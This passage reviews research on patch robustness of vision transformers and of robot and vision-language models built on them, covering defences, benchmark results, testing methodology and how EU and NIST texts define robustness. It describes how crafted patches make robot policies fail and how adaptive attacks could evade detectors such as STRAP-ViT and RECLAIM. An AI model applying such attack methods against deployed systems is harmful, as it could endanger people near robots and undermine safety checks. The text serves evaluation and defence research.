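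Adversarial training would expose the network to the worst changes, but generating them with five gradient steps makes training about five times as long. Guo and colleagues use replacement by noise as a cheaper substitute and search only for the most harmful positions. A small second network selects the 10% of image patches whose replacement most disturbs the transformer's internal features. The transformer learns to classify the clean image while keeping its features for the damaged image close to those for the clean one. In symbols, with F for the transformer and C for the network that selects the patches,

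$$\min_F\max_C\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{class}}(x)+\lambda L_{\text{align}}(x,\hat x)\big]$$

where x̂ is the damaged image, L_align is the distance between the two sets of features, averaged over the attention layers, and λ sets its importance.

In one example, the similarity between the attention maps for the clean and damaged images rose from 0.43 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. On CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 92.35% to 94.14% for a larger RVT and from 93.14% to 94.59% for another robust transformer, FAN.

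These gains are in robustness to natural corruption, which was the aim. The training searches for the worst patch positions but fills them with random pixels, whereas an attacker can optimise the pixels too. Attention that is stable under random noise may not be stable under a pattern designed to capture it.

Qin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* that too much tolerance can also be a weakness. Shuffling the image patches, or transforming them in other ways that destroy the object's shape, often leaves a transformer's answer unchanged. In their view, the features that survive such changes are not robust. They therefore use the transformed images as negative examples, adding a loss that pushes the network's representation of a transformed image away from that of the original. They report improved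 robustness, even for networks pre-trained on large datasets.

This is compatible with the method of Guo and colleagues, who pull the two representations together, because the two methods deal with different kinds of damage. A picture of a dog with 10% of its patches covered still shows a dog, and the network should recognise it. If all the patches are shuffled, the picture may contain only dog-like texture, and a network that still classifies it as a dog is relying on evidence that is easy to fake. PatchCleanser needs the network to tolerate covered patches and doesn't benefit from tolerance of shuffling.

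### Filters and detectors without a proof

Other defences are meant to suppress the patch's effect in the image or inside the network, but they come with no proof that they succeed. Salman and colleagues mention two earlier examples, one based on digital watermarking and the other on smoothing the image's gradients. Both looked effective until other researchers tested them against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

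Filtered-ViT, by Khanal and colleagues, filters the image and then takes a vote over partial views, as Salman and colleagues do. The filter replaces each pixel's colour with a weighted median of the colours around it, combining the results from windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. Nearby pixels, similar colours and areas of high attention get more weight. Median filters are good at removing isolated wrong pixels, so the method should suit scanner noise and similar faults. Its accuracy is 79.8% on clean ImageNet pictures and 46.3% under four 1% patches.

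Khanal and colleagues describe an attack that optimises the patches against a classifier's output without accounting for the filter. The attack is therefore not adaptive, and the 46.3% applies only to patches made without regard to the defence. Such patches can be so fragile that moving them by one pixel disables nearly all of them, but a one-pixel shift would not be a real defence, because the attacker could optimise the patch for the new position.

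An adaptive attacker would include the filter in the gradient calculation, and the filter's design could allow such an attack to succeed. A patch covering 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide. At more than half of its pixels, even the filter's largest window contains only colours the attacker chose, so the filter can blur the pattern but can't restore the original picture. Patterns made of larger, smoother blotches might survive the blurring.

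The patches' positions also make the test easier. Khanal and colleagues always put them in the corners, where two patches on the same side cover the same columns. If the defence uses vertical strips that wrap around the edge, as Salman and colleagues' does, four corner patches affect at most 62 of 224 strips, whereas four patches spread across the width could affect 160.

The strips alone would still provide a guarantee with a filter in front if the filter mixed only nearby pixels. A 7-pixel window would spread the patch's influence by 3 pixels on each side, so the defender could add 6 to m in the formula for Δ. But Filtered-ViT's weights can also depend on an attention map. If the network computes that map from the whole image, a patch in one corner can change the filter's effect anywhere, and the number of affected strips no longer limits the damage.

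Khanal and colleagues claim "unified robustness" to adversarial and natural damage, based on the ImageNet results and a case study of X-ray images with scanner noise and covered areas. A fixed test is appropriate for the natural faults in the case study because scanner noise doesn't adapt to the filter. But robustness to crafted patches has to be shown with an adaptive test, so the case study adds no evidence for it.

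*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the patch among the tokens instead of the pixels. It converts each token's entries into a probability distribution and uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much this differs from the average distribution at the same position in clean images. It then selects the two to eight most unusual tokens, depending on the setting, and alters them with a random combination of three operations: limiting their size, shrinking and shifting them, and passing them through a softmax. The defence needs no training. With a base-sized ViT and DINOv2, accuracy under four existing attacks was within 2 to 3 points of accuracy on clean images.

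All four attacks are older than STRAP-ViT, and none was designed to defeat it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as a future possibility and argue that the random choice of operations would make them extremely difficult. The random choice offers less protection than this suggests, because using one or more of the three operations in any order gives only 15 combinations for each token. The operations can also have random settings, but an attacker can optimise a patch over many random draws, much as Brown and colleagues optimised theirs over many positions and rotations.

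The detection step isn't random, so an attacker who knows the reference distributions could add a term to the loss that keeps the patch's tokens close to them. The defence would then alter harmless tokens instead. The added term would restrict the attacker's choice of pixels, which might make some attacks fail, but only an experiment could show how many. So far, the results support only the conclusion that patches from existing attacks produce unusual tokens and that altering those tokens usually disables the patches.

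## Vision transformers inside vision-language and robot-control models

Many systems use a vision transformer only as an image encoder and pass its output to a language model. Vision-language models do this to answer questions about pictures. Vision-language-action models, or robot policies, output movements for a robot arm instead of words. Crafted patches disrupt robot policies far more than random patches do, although random patches also do real harm to some of them.

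### From image patches to movements

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenVLA, a widely used open robot policy, turns a camera image and an instruction into arm movements. Two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP, convert the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into tokens like those the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the instruction, and a final component turns the result into the numbers, typically seven, that control the arm.

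An image classifier such as DeiT predicts a label from the class token alone, but OpenVLA's language model receives tokens from the whole image. A crafted patch can therefore draw attention twice, first inside the vision encoder and again when the language model attends to the visual tokens.

Unlike a wrong label, a wrong movement can also affect later predictions. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, predicts eight movements at a time, so one corrupted observation can spoil all eight. The arm then ends up in the wrong place, which changes the next image, and the patch is usually still in view.

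Many systems share the same few encoders, so an attacker may not need to know what a system does. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) used only the encoder to craft faint changes to whole images. One part of their loss pushed the last layer's attention away from its clean pattern, and another changed the encoder's output. With changes of at most 8/255, CLIP's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures fell to 0%. BLIP-2, a captioning model, dropped from 1.29 to 0.07 on a measure of similarity to human captions.

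The attention part alone did more damage than the output part alone in captioning, depth estimation and segmentation, and less in classification and retrieval. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the importance of spatial relations in the first three tasks. Robot control also depends on where things are, so it may be similarly vulnerable. However, the attack transferred poorly. Images made for CLIP's transformer made a version of CLIP with a CNN encoder miss the right caption only about 6% of the time. The study has no random-noise control, so it doesn't measure the gap between random and crafted damage.

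### Natural damage to vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on natural damage. It tests 11 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions with 49 kinds of image change, most at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine of the models.

On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, the models scored 85% to 91% with clean images. The most harmful change was "upsample", a resampling operation, which lowered every model's score by 26 to 34 points at its highest severity. Elastic stretching lowered scores by 23 to 29 points. The strongest JPEG compression lowered scores by only 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. Covering the centre of the picture had an intermediate effect on Molmo2-4B, which lost 9 points with the largest mask and 33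 with "upsample".

How bad a damaged picture looks is therefore a poor guide to how much the damage harms these models. The mildest glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, and stronger versions did less harm to the Qwen and InternVL families. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini suspect that resampling and distortion disrupt the local structure that the encoder expects within each image patch. This would fit the results for missing squares, where damage that cut across the patch grid hurt the base-sized ViT much more than damage that followed it. But the benchmark doesn't compare encoders with and without image patches, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

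A small loss of accuracy can also mean that a model hardly used the image. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions, removing the image lowered accuracy by 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. One model did slightly better on average with damaged images than with clean ones.

These figures are not directly comparable with the robot results below, because the benchmark changes the whole image, tests different models and scores answers to questions. It also includes no crafted attacks, so it does not measure the gap between random and crafted patches in question answering.

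### Random and crafted patches on robot policies

Several studies tested both kinds of patch on the same robot policy. Most used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each, and the tasks in Long take the most steps.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, studied attention capture in three policies: OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which has a different design. One term of their attack, AGSD, draws attention towards the patch from the tokens that determine the robot's actions. Two other terms disturb the image features and their match with the instruction. The patches covered 5% of the image. The table gives the percentage of attempts that failed.

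| Policy | Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 14.2 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.2 |
| OpenVLA | Random | 35.8 | 44.6 | 42.0 | 75.6 |
| OpenVLA | Full attack | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Random | 10.0 | 20.4 | 16.2 | 32.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Full attack | 97.2 | 93.6 | 100 | 100 |
| π0 | None | 3.4 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 42.0 |
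| π0 | Random | 6.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 48.6 |
| π0 | Full attack | 48.8 | 50.4 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

The gap between random and crafted patches is large for all three policies, but the random patch also does considerable harm. On OpenVLA, it accounts for between a quarter and just over half of the failures that the full attack adds, depending on the suite. On π0, the share is only 6% to 17%. A study that compared the attack only with clean images would attribute all the added failures to the optimisation.

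Zhang and colleagues also tested the attention term alone on OpenVLA, and it raised the failure rate. Using the other two terms without it also raised the rate, and the full attack was the strongest on every suite. They show these results in a chart and give no exact rates in the text. Evidently, an attack can cause failures either by capturing attention or by disturbing the features without targeting attention.

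How much harm a random patch does probably depends on where it is placed. Zhang and colleagues placed patches anywhere in the image, so some may have covered the gripper or the object. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, kept their patches on the background and used a stricter control, the crafted patch with its pixels shuffled. OpenVLA succeeded in 68.8% of attempts with no patch, 69.6% with the shuffled patch and 0% with the crafted one. The two patches had the same colours, size and positions, so in this test all the harm came from how the pixels were arranged.

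A patch can be unoptimised without being random, though. In *Detect and Suppress* (2026), Horiba, Aoki and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a robot gripper into the camera view of π0.5, the successor to π0. With the picture visible for ten short intervals, success fell from 54.4% to 4.4%. A patch optimised with UADA, an existing attack from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025), reduced it only to 26.0%. The attacker could have used the gripper picture too, so the optimised patch was not the worst possible one. A false gripper may be especially disruptive because the policy has to track the real one.

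Physical trials are less common. Zhang and colleagues printed their patch and ran 100 trials per condition on each of three tasks with a PiPER robot arm. The average success rate fell from 72% to 23%, and the rate on the hardest task, stacking, fell from 66% to 14%. The trials show that the attack works outside a simulator, but not how much of the drop comes from the patch's crafted pattern, because the results table has no success rate for a random printed patch.

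### Errors that outlast the patch

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured what happens to a robot after a crafted patch is removed. They let the patch disrupt OpenVLA-OFT in the simulator, then removed it and let the same policy continue with clean images and the same number of steps left. They ran 100 episodes per suite, but up to about 30% dropped out of the comparison because not every version of the episode reached the point of removal.

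The controls separate several possible causes. One used a random patch of the same size in the same place. Another used no patch but added random errors to the robot's movements, as large as those the crafted patch had caused. A third added errors of the same size but kept them in one random direction throughout an episode. The table shows how often the robot still finished the task, in per cent, after five further groups of eight movements (two seconds of control).

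| Disturbance before removal | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Random patch | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| Random movement errors of equal size | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Equal errors in one fixed direction | 87.0 | 85.4 |
| Crafted patch | 36.2 | 39.3 |

The gap between random and crafted damage also appears in the robot's movements. Errors of the same size did far less harm when their direction was random, even if that direction stayed constant. Wu and colleagues did not identify what makes the crafted errors worse. No object left the workspace, and in every failure the robot ran out of steps, so the patch seems to have put it in positions from which it couldn't finish in time.

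They also trained the policy to cope while the patch stayed in view. On Long, success stayed at 7.7% after training on images with natural changes in appearance. Training on images with crafted patches raised it to 41–49% when the retrained policy took over after one group of movements, but only to 21% or 22% when it took over after five. Each run had just 26 episodes, and the test patches, although new, were made to attack the original policy rather than the retrained one.

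### Transfer, and attacks that fit the policy

A universal patch can transfer well between related robot policies, whereas patches optimised for a single image rarely fool a second image classifier. Lu and colleagues optimised a patch on an OpenVLA model trained for the Long suite and tested it on an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites. The success rate fell from 98.3% to 5.8%, while patches from earlier attacks left it between 41% and 69%. On OpenVLA-OFT models trained separately for each suite, the new patch reduced the average success rate from 97.0% to 43.5%.

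These policies share a common origin, and Lu and colleagues found that a linear map could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's visual features from another's. So a feature direction that disturbs one policy is not close to a random direction for a related one. They report that their method also strengthens attacks on π0, which they describe as the hardest case.

The "simulated" and "physical" columns in Lu and colleagues' main table refer to the data used to train the model on which the patch was made. The success rates in both columns come from LIBERO, so they are simulation results. With a patch made on a model trained on real-world robot data, success on the first target was 40.3% instead of 5.8%. The table has no random patch, but they chose patch positions that did not cover objects, which makes simple obstruction a less likely explanation.

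π0 looks fairly robust in the table from Zhang and colleagues, and an earlier benchmark reached the same conclusion. *DRIFT* attributes that conclusion to attacks that ignored how π0 produces movements. The model starts with random noise and refines it in steps, so an early error can carry through to the end. An attack that took this into account, with a patch covering about 2% of the wrist camera's image, made π0 fail on 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. A less well-matched version of the same attack managed 77.5%. Both figures come from simulation, with full access to the model's weights when making the patch.

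### Defences for robot policies

Three defences from 2026 target attention or other internal signals. The table gives percentage success rates in simulation. Each study used its own attacks and settings, so the defences can't be ranked by comparing rows.

| Defence | Policy | No patch, no defence | Crafted patch, no defence | Crafted patch, with defence | Patch optimised against the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
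| SARF (Zhang and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 76.8 | 0 | 71.4 | Yes |
| RECLAIM (Zhu and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 68.8 | 0 | 52.9 | No |
| Feature suppression (Horiba and colleagues), patch visible at intervals | π0.5 | 54.4 | 26.0 | 32.4 | No |
| Feature suppression, patch always visible | π0.5 | 54.4 | 12.4 | 9.0 | No |

SARF retrains only the image encoder. It keeps the attention of the action-related tokens close to that of an unattacked copy of the model, and also preserves the image features and the relations between them. Without the attention part, the failure rate on Spatial was 87.5% instead of 17.0%. Zhang and colleagues optimised the AGSD patch again on the defended model, so this is the strongest test of the three. But they kept the same attack objective, which puts most of its weight on attention, which SARF protects. An attack that relied more on the content a patch passes on might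 do better. On the physical robot, SARF raised success under the printed patch from 23% to 65%, but this test reused the same patch for the defended and undefended policies.

RECLAIM, from November 2026, needs no training. It searches for image areas that keep receiving attention for reasons the robot's own arm doesn't explain. It then tries local edits, such as blurring an area or filling it in from its surroundings, and favours those that reduce both the attention there and the uncertainty in the policy's next movement. It repeats the search every 20 steps. Using the same settings against four attacks, it restored success rates to between 38% and 55%.

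Zhu and colleagues generated all the patches beforehand and report no attack adapted to RECLAIM. The defence would have little to detect if a patch did harm without attracting unusual attention. With the harmless shuffled patch, when there was nothing to repair, the defence lowered success from 69.6% to 61.3%, and on the Long suite from 43.3% to 18.3%. It also roughly doubled the average time per control step, from 265 to 549 milliseconds.

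In October 2026, Horiba and colleagues defended the policy by changing its internal state instead of the image. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into separate features, and found one feature that became active when a patch was present. The defence weakens this feature only when a simple detector that monitors the internal state finds a patch. Weakening the feature all the time reduced π0.5's success rate without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%.

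The 6.4-point gain in the table is the largest of four against intermittent UADA patches. The other three were between 1.0 and 2.4 points and could easily be due to chance, with 500 attempts per setting. The detector also flagged every frame containing a patch of random noise, so it doesn't distinguish crafted patches from random ones. The patches targeted the undefended policy, and Horiba and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew of the detector or the suppressed feature.

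## How to test and report a claim of patch robustness

A claim of patch robustness covers only the kinds of damage the tester tried. DeiT-small keeps most of its correct answers when noise and weather effects cover half of an image, but loses most of them when a single crafted patch is added. Each step of a useful test prevents a particular error, and the order matters because a tester who sets the limits after seeing the results can choose limits that make the network look more robust.

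### Setting up the test

The tester first writes down the threat model: how many patches the attacker may add, how large they are, where they may go and which colours they may contain. The threat model must also state whether one pattern has to work on many images and whether any wrong answer counts as a success. Without these limits, nobody can tell which attacks would refute the claim. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, whether DeiT-small or ResNet-50 performed better depended on the limit on pixel changes alone.

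The threat model also includes what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of attacker. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond its answers to queries, and grey-box attackers fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against a worst-case adversary. A tester who runs only black-box attacks can't claim robustness to an attacker who has downloaded the network's weights.

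Next, the tester applies natural and crafted damage to the same images, over the same area and at the same positions. Otherwise, area or position could explain a difference in the results. Gu and colleagues did not match the areas in their main comparison. Their conclusion still holds, because the crafted patches did more harm with less area, but the size of the gap between natural and crafted damage at equal area is unknown. A matched test could pick four grid cells in each of 1,000 photographs, corrupt them in 15 ways, and then let the attacker optimise the same four cells. The tester could count the photographs on which the network withstands every corruption but fails under attack.

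Testers should also make a control version of each image, with random pixels in the same cells. Without it, they may attribute harm to the optimisation when it was caused by covering part of the image. This harm was tiny for Gu and colleagues' single patches but considerable for the robot policy OpenVLA.

The control should get as many tries as the attack. A search with 10,000 steps examines up to 10,000 patterns and succeeds if any one of them fools the network, so a fair control is the most damaging of 10,000 random patterns. If none of them fools the network on a given photograph, the 3/N bound implies that at most 0.03% of such random patterns would fool it on that photograph.

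### Strengthening the attack

The tester then makes the attack stronger until the results stop changing, to avoid mistaking a weak attack for a robust network. The simplest ways are to double the number of steps and to restart from new random pixels. But the results may stop changing only because this kind of search is stuck, so the tester also has to vary the loss and the update rule. Lovisotto and colleagues brought the base-sized ViT's accuracy close to zero this way, without adding steps.

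A few checks can expose a faulty attack:

- Accuracy should not rise when the attacker gets more freedom, as it did in one of Fu and colleagues' tests.
- A random search should not beat a gradient search that has the same limits.
- An attacker who may repaint the entire image should succeed practically every time, since they could replace it with a picture of something else.

If an attack fails one of these checks, high robust accuracy is poor evidence of robustness, because the gradients may be misleading the search.

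The attack also has to search for the best position. A 16×16 patch fits into a 224×224 image at 209², or 43,681, positions, and only 196 of these are aligned with the transformer's grid. Fixing the patch in a corner favours CNNs, since ResNet50 is more vulnerable in the centre. Testing only aligned positions also favours CNNs, since alignment helps an attacker only against a transformer.

Running the full attack at every patch position would take too much compute, but a short run at many positions shows where a long one is worthwhile. Croce and Hein's two-stage search takes 42,340 steps per image, whereas running all 500 steps at all 365 positions would take 182,500.

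If the network has a defence, the attack has to be adaptive. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, because many earlier defences did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. The tester includes the defence in the gradient calculation, averages over any randomness in it, and adds a loss term that helps the patch escape detection. Certified accuracy does not require an adaptive attack, because it is based on a proof.

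### Summarising the results

The tester should report the worst case for each image as well as the average. For the worst case, an image counts as a failure if any tested patch at any tested position fools the network.

The same rule applies to several attacks. If two attacks each leave 40% accuracy, together they can leave anything from 0% to 40%, depending on how many images the network classifies correctly under both. AutoAttack combines its four attacks this way, as Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *EasyRobust*, a toolkit for training and testing vision models.

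A tester comparing architectures needs networks trained the same way, or they will attribute the effects of the training recipe to the architecture. Four adversarially trained networks used in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the problem. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4/255 across the whole image.

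| Network | Type | Parameters | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 million | 42.2% |
| ViT, base | Transformer | 86.6 million | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 million | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 62.3% |

The 20-point gap between ResNet-101 and Swin-L may not be due to attention, because Swin-L also has more than four times as many parameters and was trained longer with stronger augmentation. ConvNeXt-L, a CNN with about the same size and a similar training schedule, is only 2.2 points behind Swin-L, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 1,000 test images.

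### A report on DeiT-small and ResNet50

The figures from Gu and colleagues are enough for a short report on two networks:

> DeiT-small and ResNet50 were both trained on ImageNet with the DeiT recipe, without distillation, and have clean accuracies of 79.85% and 78.79%. Fooling rates are measured on images that both networks classify correctly. For natural damage, 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity were applied to 160 of 196 image patches chosen at random, which fooled DeiT-small on 22.1% of images and ResNet50 on 43.4%. For crafted damage, one 16×16 patch of any colours was made for each image, with full access to the weights and up to 10,000 gradient steps. Averaged over aligned positions, it fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. At random positions, it fooled DeiT-small on 47.9%. As a control, patches made for a different network had a fooling rate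 of at most 2.2%. The tests did not cover natural and crafted damage over equal areas, patches of random pixels, other search methods, the best position for each image, or printed patches.

The next table lists some sentences that a reader might want to take from this report.

| Sentence | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small keeps 77.9% of its correct answers under these corruptions of 160 patches. | Yes | It names the damage and its extent. |
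| An attacker with the weights and one aligned patch can overturn at least 61.5% of DeiT-small's correct answers on these images. | Yes | The attack did so, and a better one could only raise the figure. |
| ResNet50 is immune to one-patch attacks on 69.4% of images. | No | One search failed that often at an average position. A stronger search or a better position may succeed. |
| DeiT-small withstands patch damage better than ResNet50. | No | This is true of the natural test and false of the crafted one. |
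| Transformers are weaker than CNNs against crafted patches. | No | The report covers one network of each kind, and Swin did about as well as the CNNs in the same study. |
| A sticker would fool DeiT-small 47.9% of the time. | No | The attacker edited the image file, so the patch never had to survive printing or a change of angle. |
| DeiT-small is robust to patch damage. | No | One crafted patch overturns most of its answers. |

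The natural test used only the highest severity, but Gu and colleagues also tested the four milder levels in their supplement. DeiT had a lower fooling rate than ResNet at each of those four levels. These results support a broader claim about natural damage, but they don't affect the rows about attacks.

### Combining figures from different studies

For DeiT-small under one crafted patch, Gu and colleagues report a fooling rate of 61.5%, Fu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 6.25%, and Croce and Hein report a robust accuracy of 0.0%. If a table listed all three figures under "robustness", the 61.5% would look by far the best, although it is a rate of failure.

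The three figures aren't comparable, even after converting the first to a robust accuracy of roughly 31%. The first is an average over patch positions, the second comes from one position chosen using the attention weights, and the third is the worst result from a search of 365 positions. The test images and trained weights may also differ.

Vassilev and colleagues call results in this field "routinely incomparable" because papers rely on different assumptions and methods. A table that combines several studies should give the metric, patch size, rule for choosing positions, attack and training for every row.

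### Can a corruption score replace an attack?

Corruption tests take much less computation than attacks. Testing a model on all 75 ImageNet-C versions of a photograph takes 75 predictions and no gradients, while Croce and Hein's search takes 42,340 gradient steps. If the corruption score predicted the attack score, it would save a great deal of work.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 image classifiers on 106 benchmarks and under AutoAttack. They mainly wanted to know whether networks that resemble human and animal vision are harder to attack, so many of the benchmarks compare a network with brain recordings or with people's responses. A third group, which they call engineering benchmarks, measures performance on distorted or unfamiliar images and is the closest to a corruption score. They limited the attacks to changing each pixel value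 by at most 0.25/255, 0.5/255 or 1/255, so that the networks' scores would spread out instead of all falling to zero.

The average engineering score explained at most 27% of the variation in robust accuracy, and the correlation was not statistically significant at the largest of the three limits. The average score for brain recordings explained at most 13%, and the average for human responses at most 7.1%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a tester using a score that explains 27% of the variation would pick the more robust of two randomly chosen networks about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing.

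The engineering benchmarks had some of the strongest positive correlations with robust accuracy and some of the strongest negative ones. The best predictors concerned texture and shape, and several tested whether a network classifies an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else. With 106 benchmarks, a few will correlate with robust accuracy by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation when the best predictors all measure related things. But a benchmark that predicts robustness to faint changes may not predict robustness to patches. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a network trained to recognise shapes resisted pasted textures no better than an ordinary one.

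Hoak and colleagues also had to drop seven networks because AutoAttack would not run on them. These networks begin with a block that imitates an early stage of the visual cortex, and they alter or mask the gradients that attacks need. An earlier study had found them more robust to both attacks and common corruptions. Hoak and colleagues suggest that it may have overestimated their robustness to attacks.

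*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a more controlled test that varied only the width of a bottleneck inside a ViT. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy fell too. Accuracy under attack was low at every width, so it had little room to fall. This makes the test weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but it does show that a network can gain 27 points on corrupted images and remain easy to attack.

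An attack score also cannot replace other tests. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of their robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On images from pairs that included a given network, that network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

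All the attacks in these comparisons made faint changes across the image. It is still unknown whether corruption scores predict resistance to crafted patches across a large set of networks, and the reversed order of DeiT-small and ResNet50 is a reason for caution.

### What benchmarks cover

In 2022, Gu, Tresp and Qin argued from their comparison of ViTs and CNNs that standard robustness benchmarks should include tests of both natural and adversarial patch corruption. They presented this proposal, *Evaluating Model Robustness to Patch Perturbations*, at *Shift happens*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. The organisers wanted researchers to build a shared set of tests for ImageNet models, since most evaluations still used ImageNet itself or isolated, simulated changes like those in ImageNet-C.

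At the same workshop, Pintor et al. (2022) presented *ImageNet-Patch*, a benchmark of ready-made patches already applied to ImageNet pictures, so that researchers need not optimise new ones for every network, which takes a lot of computation and careful tuning. Pintor et al. optimised the patches against several networks at once, while varying rotation and position, so the patches would transfer to other networks.

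Pintor et al. fairly describe this as an "approximate yet faster" evaluation. Failure shows that a network is vulnerable, but a network that passes has withstood only patches made for other networks, as the base-sized ViT did in *The Unseen Adversaries*.

The main leaderboards still do not measure patch robustness. The widely used RobustBench ranks ImageNet classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4/255 allowed anywhere in the image. A crafted patch exceeds that limit at almost every pixel it covers, and AutoAttack changes pixels far outside any patch, so neither test includes the other.

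EasyRobust, from March 2025, combines AutoAttack at the same limit with seven collections of natural or altered images, including ImageNet-C, sketches and objects in unusual settings. Mao and colleagues list ImageNet-Patch among the benchmarks they had not yet included. A network can therefore have both an adversarial score and a natural one without being tested on patches of either kind. Mao and colleagues also highlight different networks for the two kinds of results, a Swin transformer for attacks and a much larger ViT for corruptions.

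### How official texts divide the subject

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act has separate rules for the two kinds of damage. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those for remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit a system's weaknesses to change what it does, including measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Snow on a camera lens would fall under paragraph 4 and a crafted patch under paragraph 5.

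Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the Act calls the first requirement robustness and the second cybersecurity, while researchers use "robustness" for both. The Act doesn't define the word, and one of its introductory recitals uses "technical robustness" to include resistance to attack. Under Article 15(2), the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but the provision doesn't mention cybersecurity. If regulators read the provision narrowly, it would cover tests with natural corruption but not tests with crafted patches.

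In NIST's taxonomy, by contrast, Vassilev and colleagues describe robustness as the ability to withstand attacks. They treat it as worst-case performance and accuracy as average-case performance. The taxonomy doesn't cover failures that occur without an attacker. So a reader of the AI Act could take "this system is robust" to mean that it withstands snow, while a reader of the taxonomy could take it to mean that it withstands crafted patches. A tester can avoid this confusion by stating which kind of damage the claim covers.

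Article 15 does not apply yet. A 2026 EU amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

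The amendment also lets some systems satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting conditions in the EU's separate law on the security of digital products. The new paragraph does not itself require any particular test, so a provider who takes this route and wants to claim robustness to crafted patches would still need to show separately how the system performs against them.
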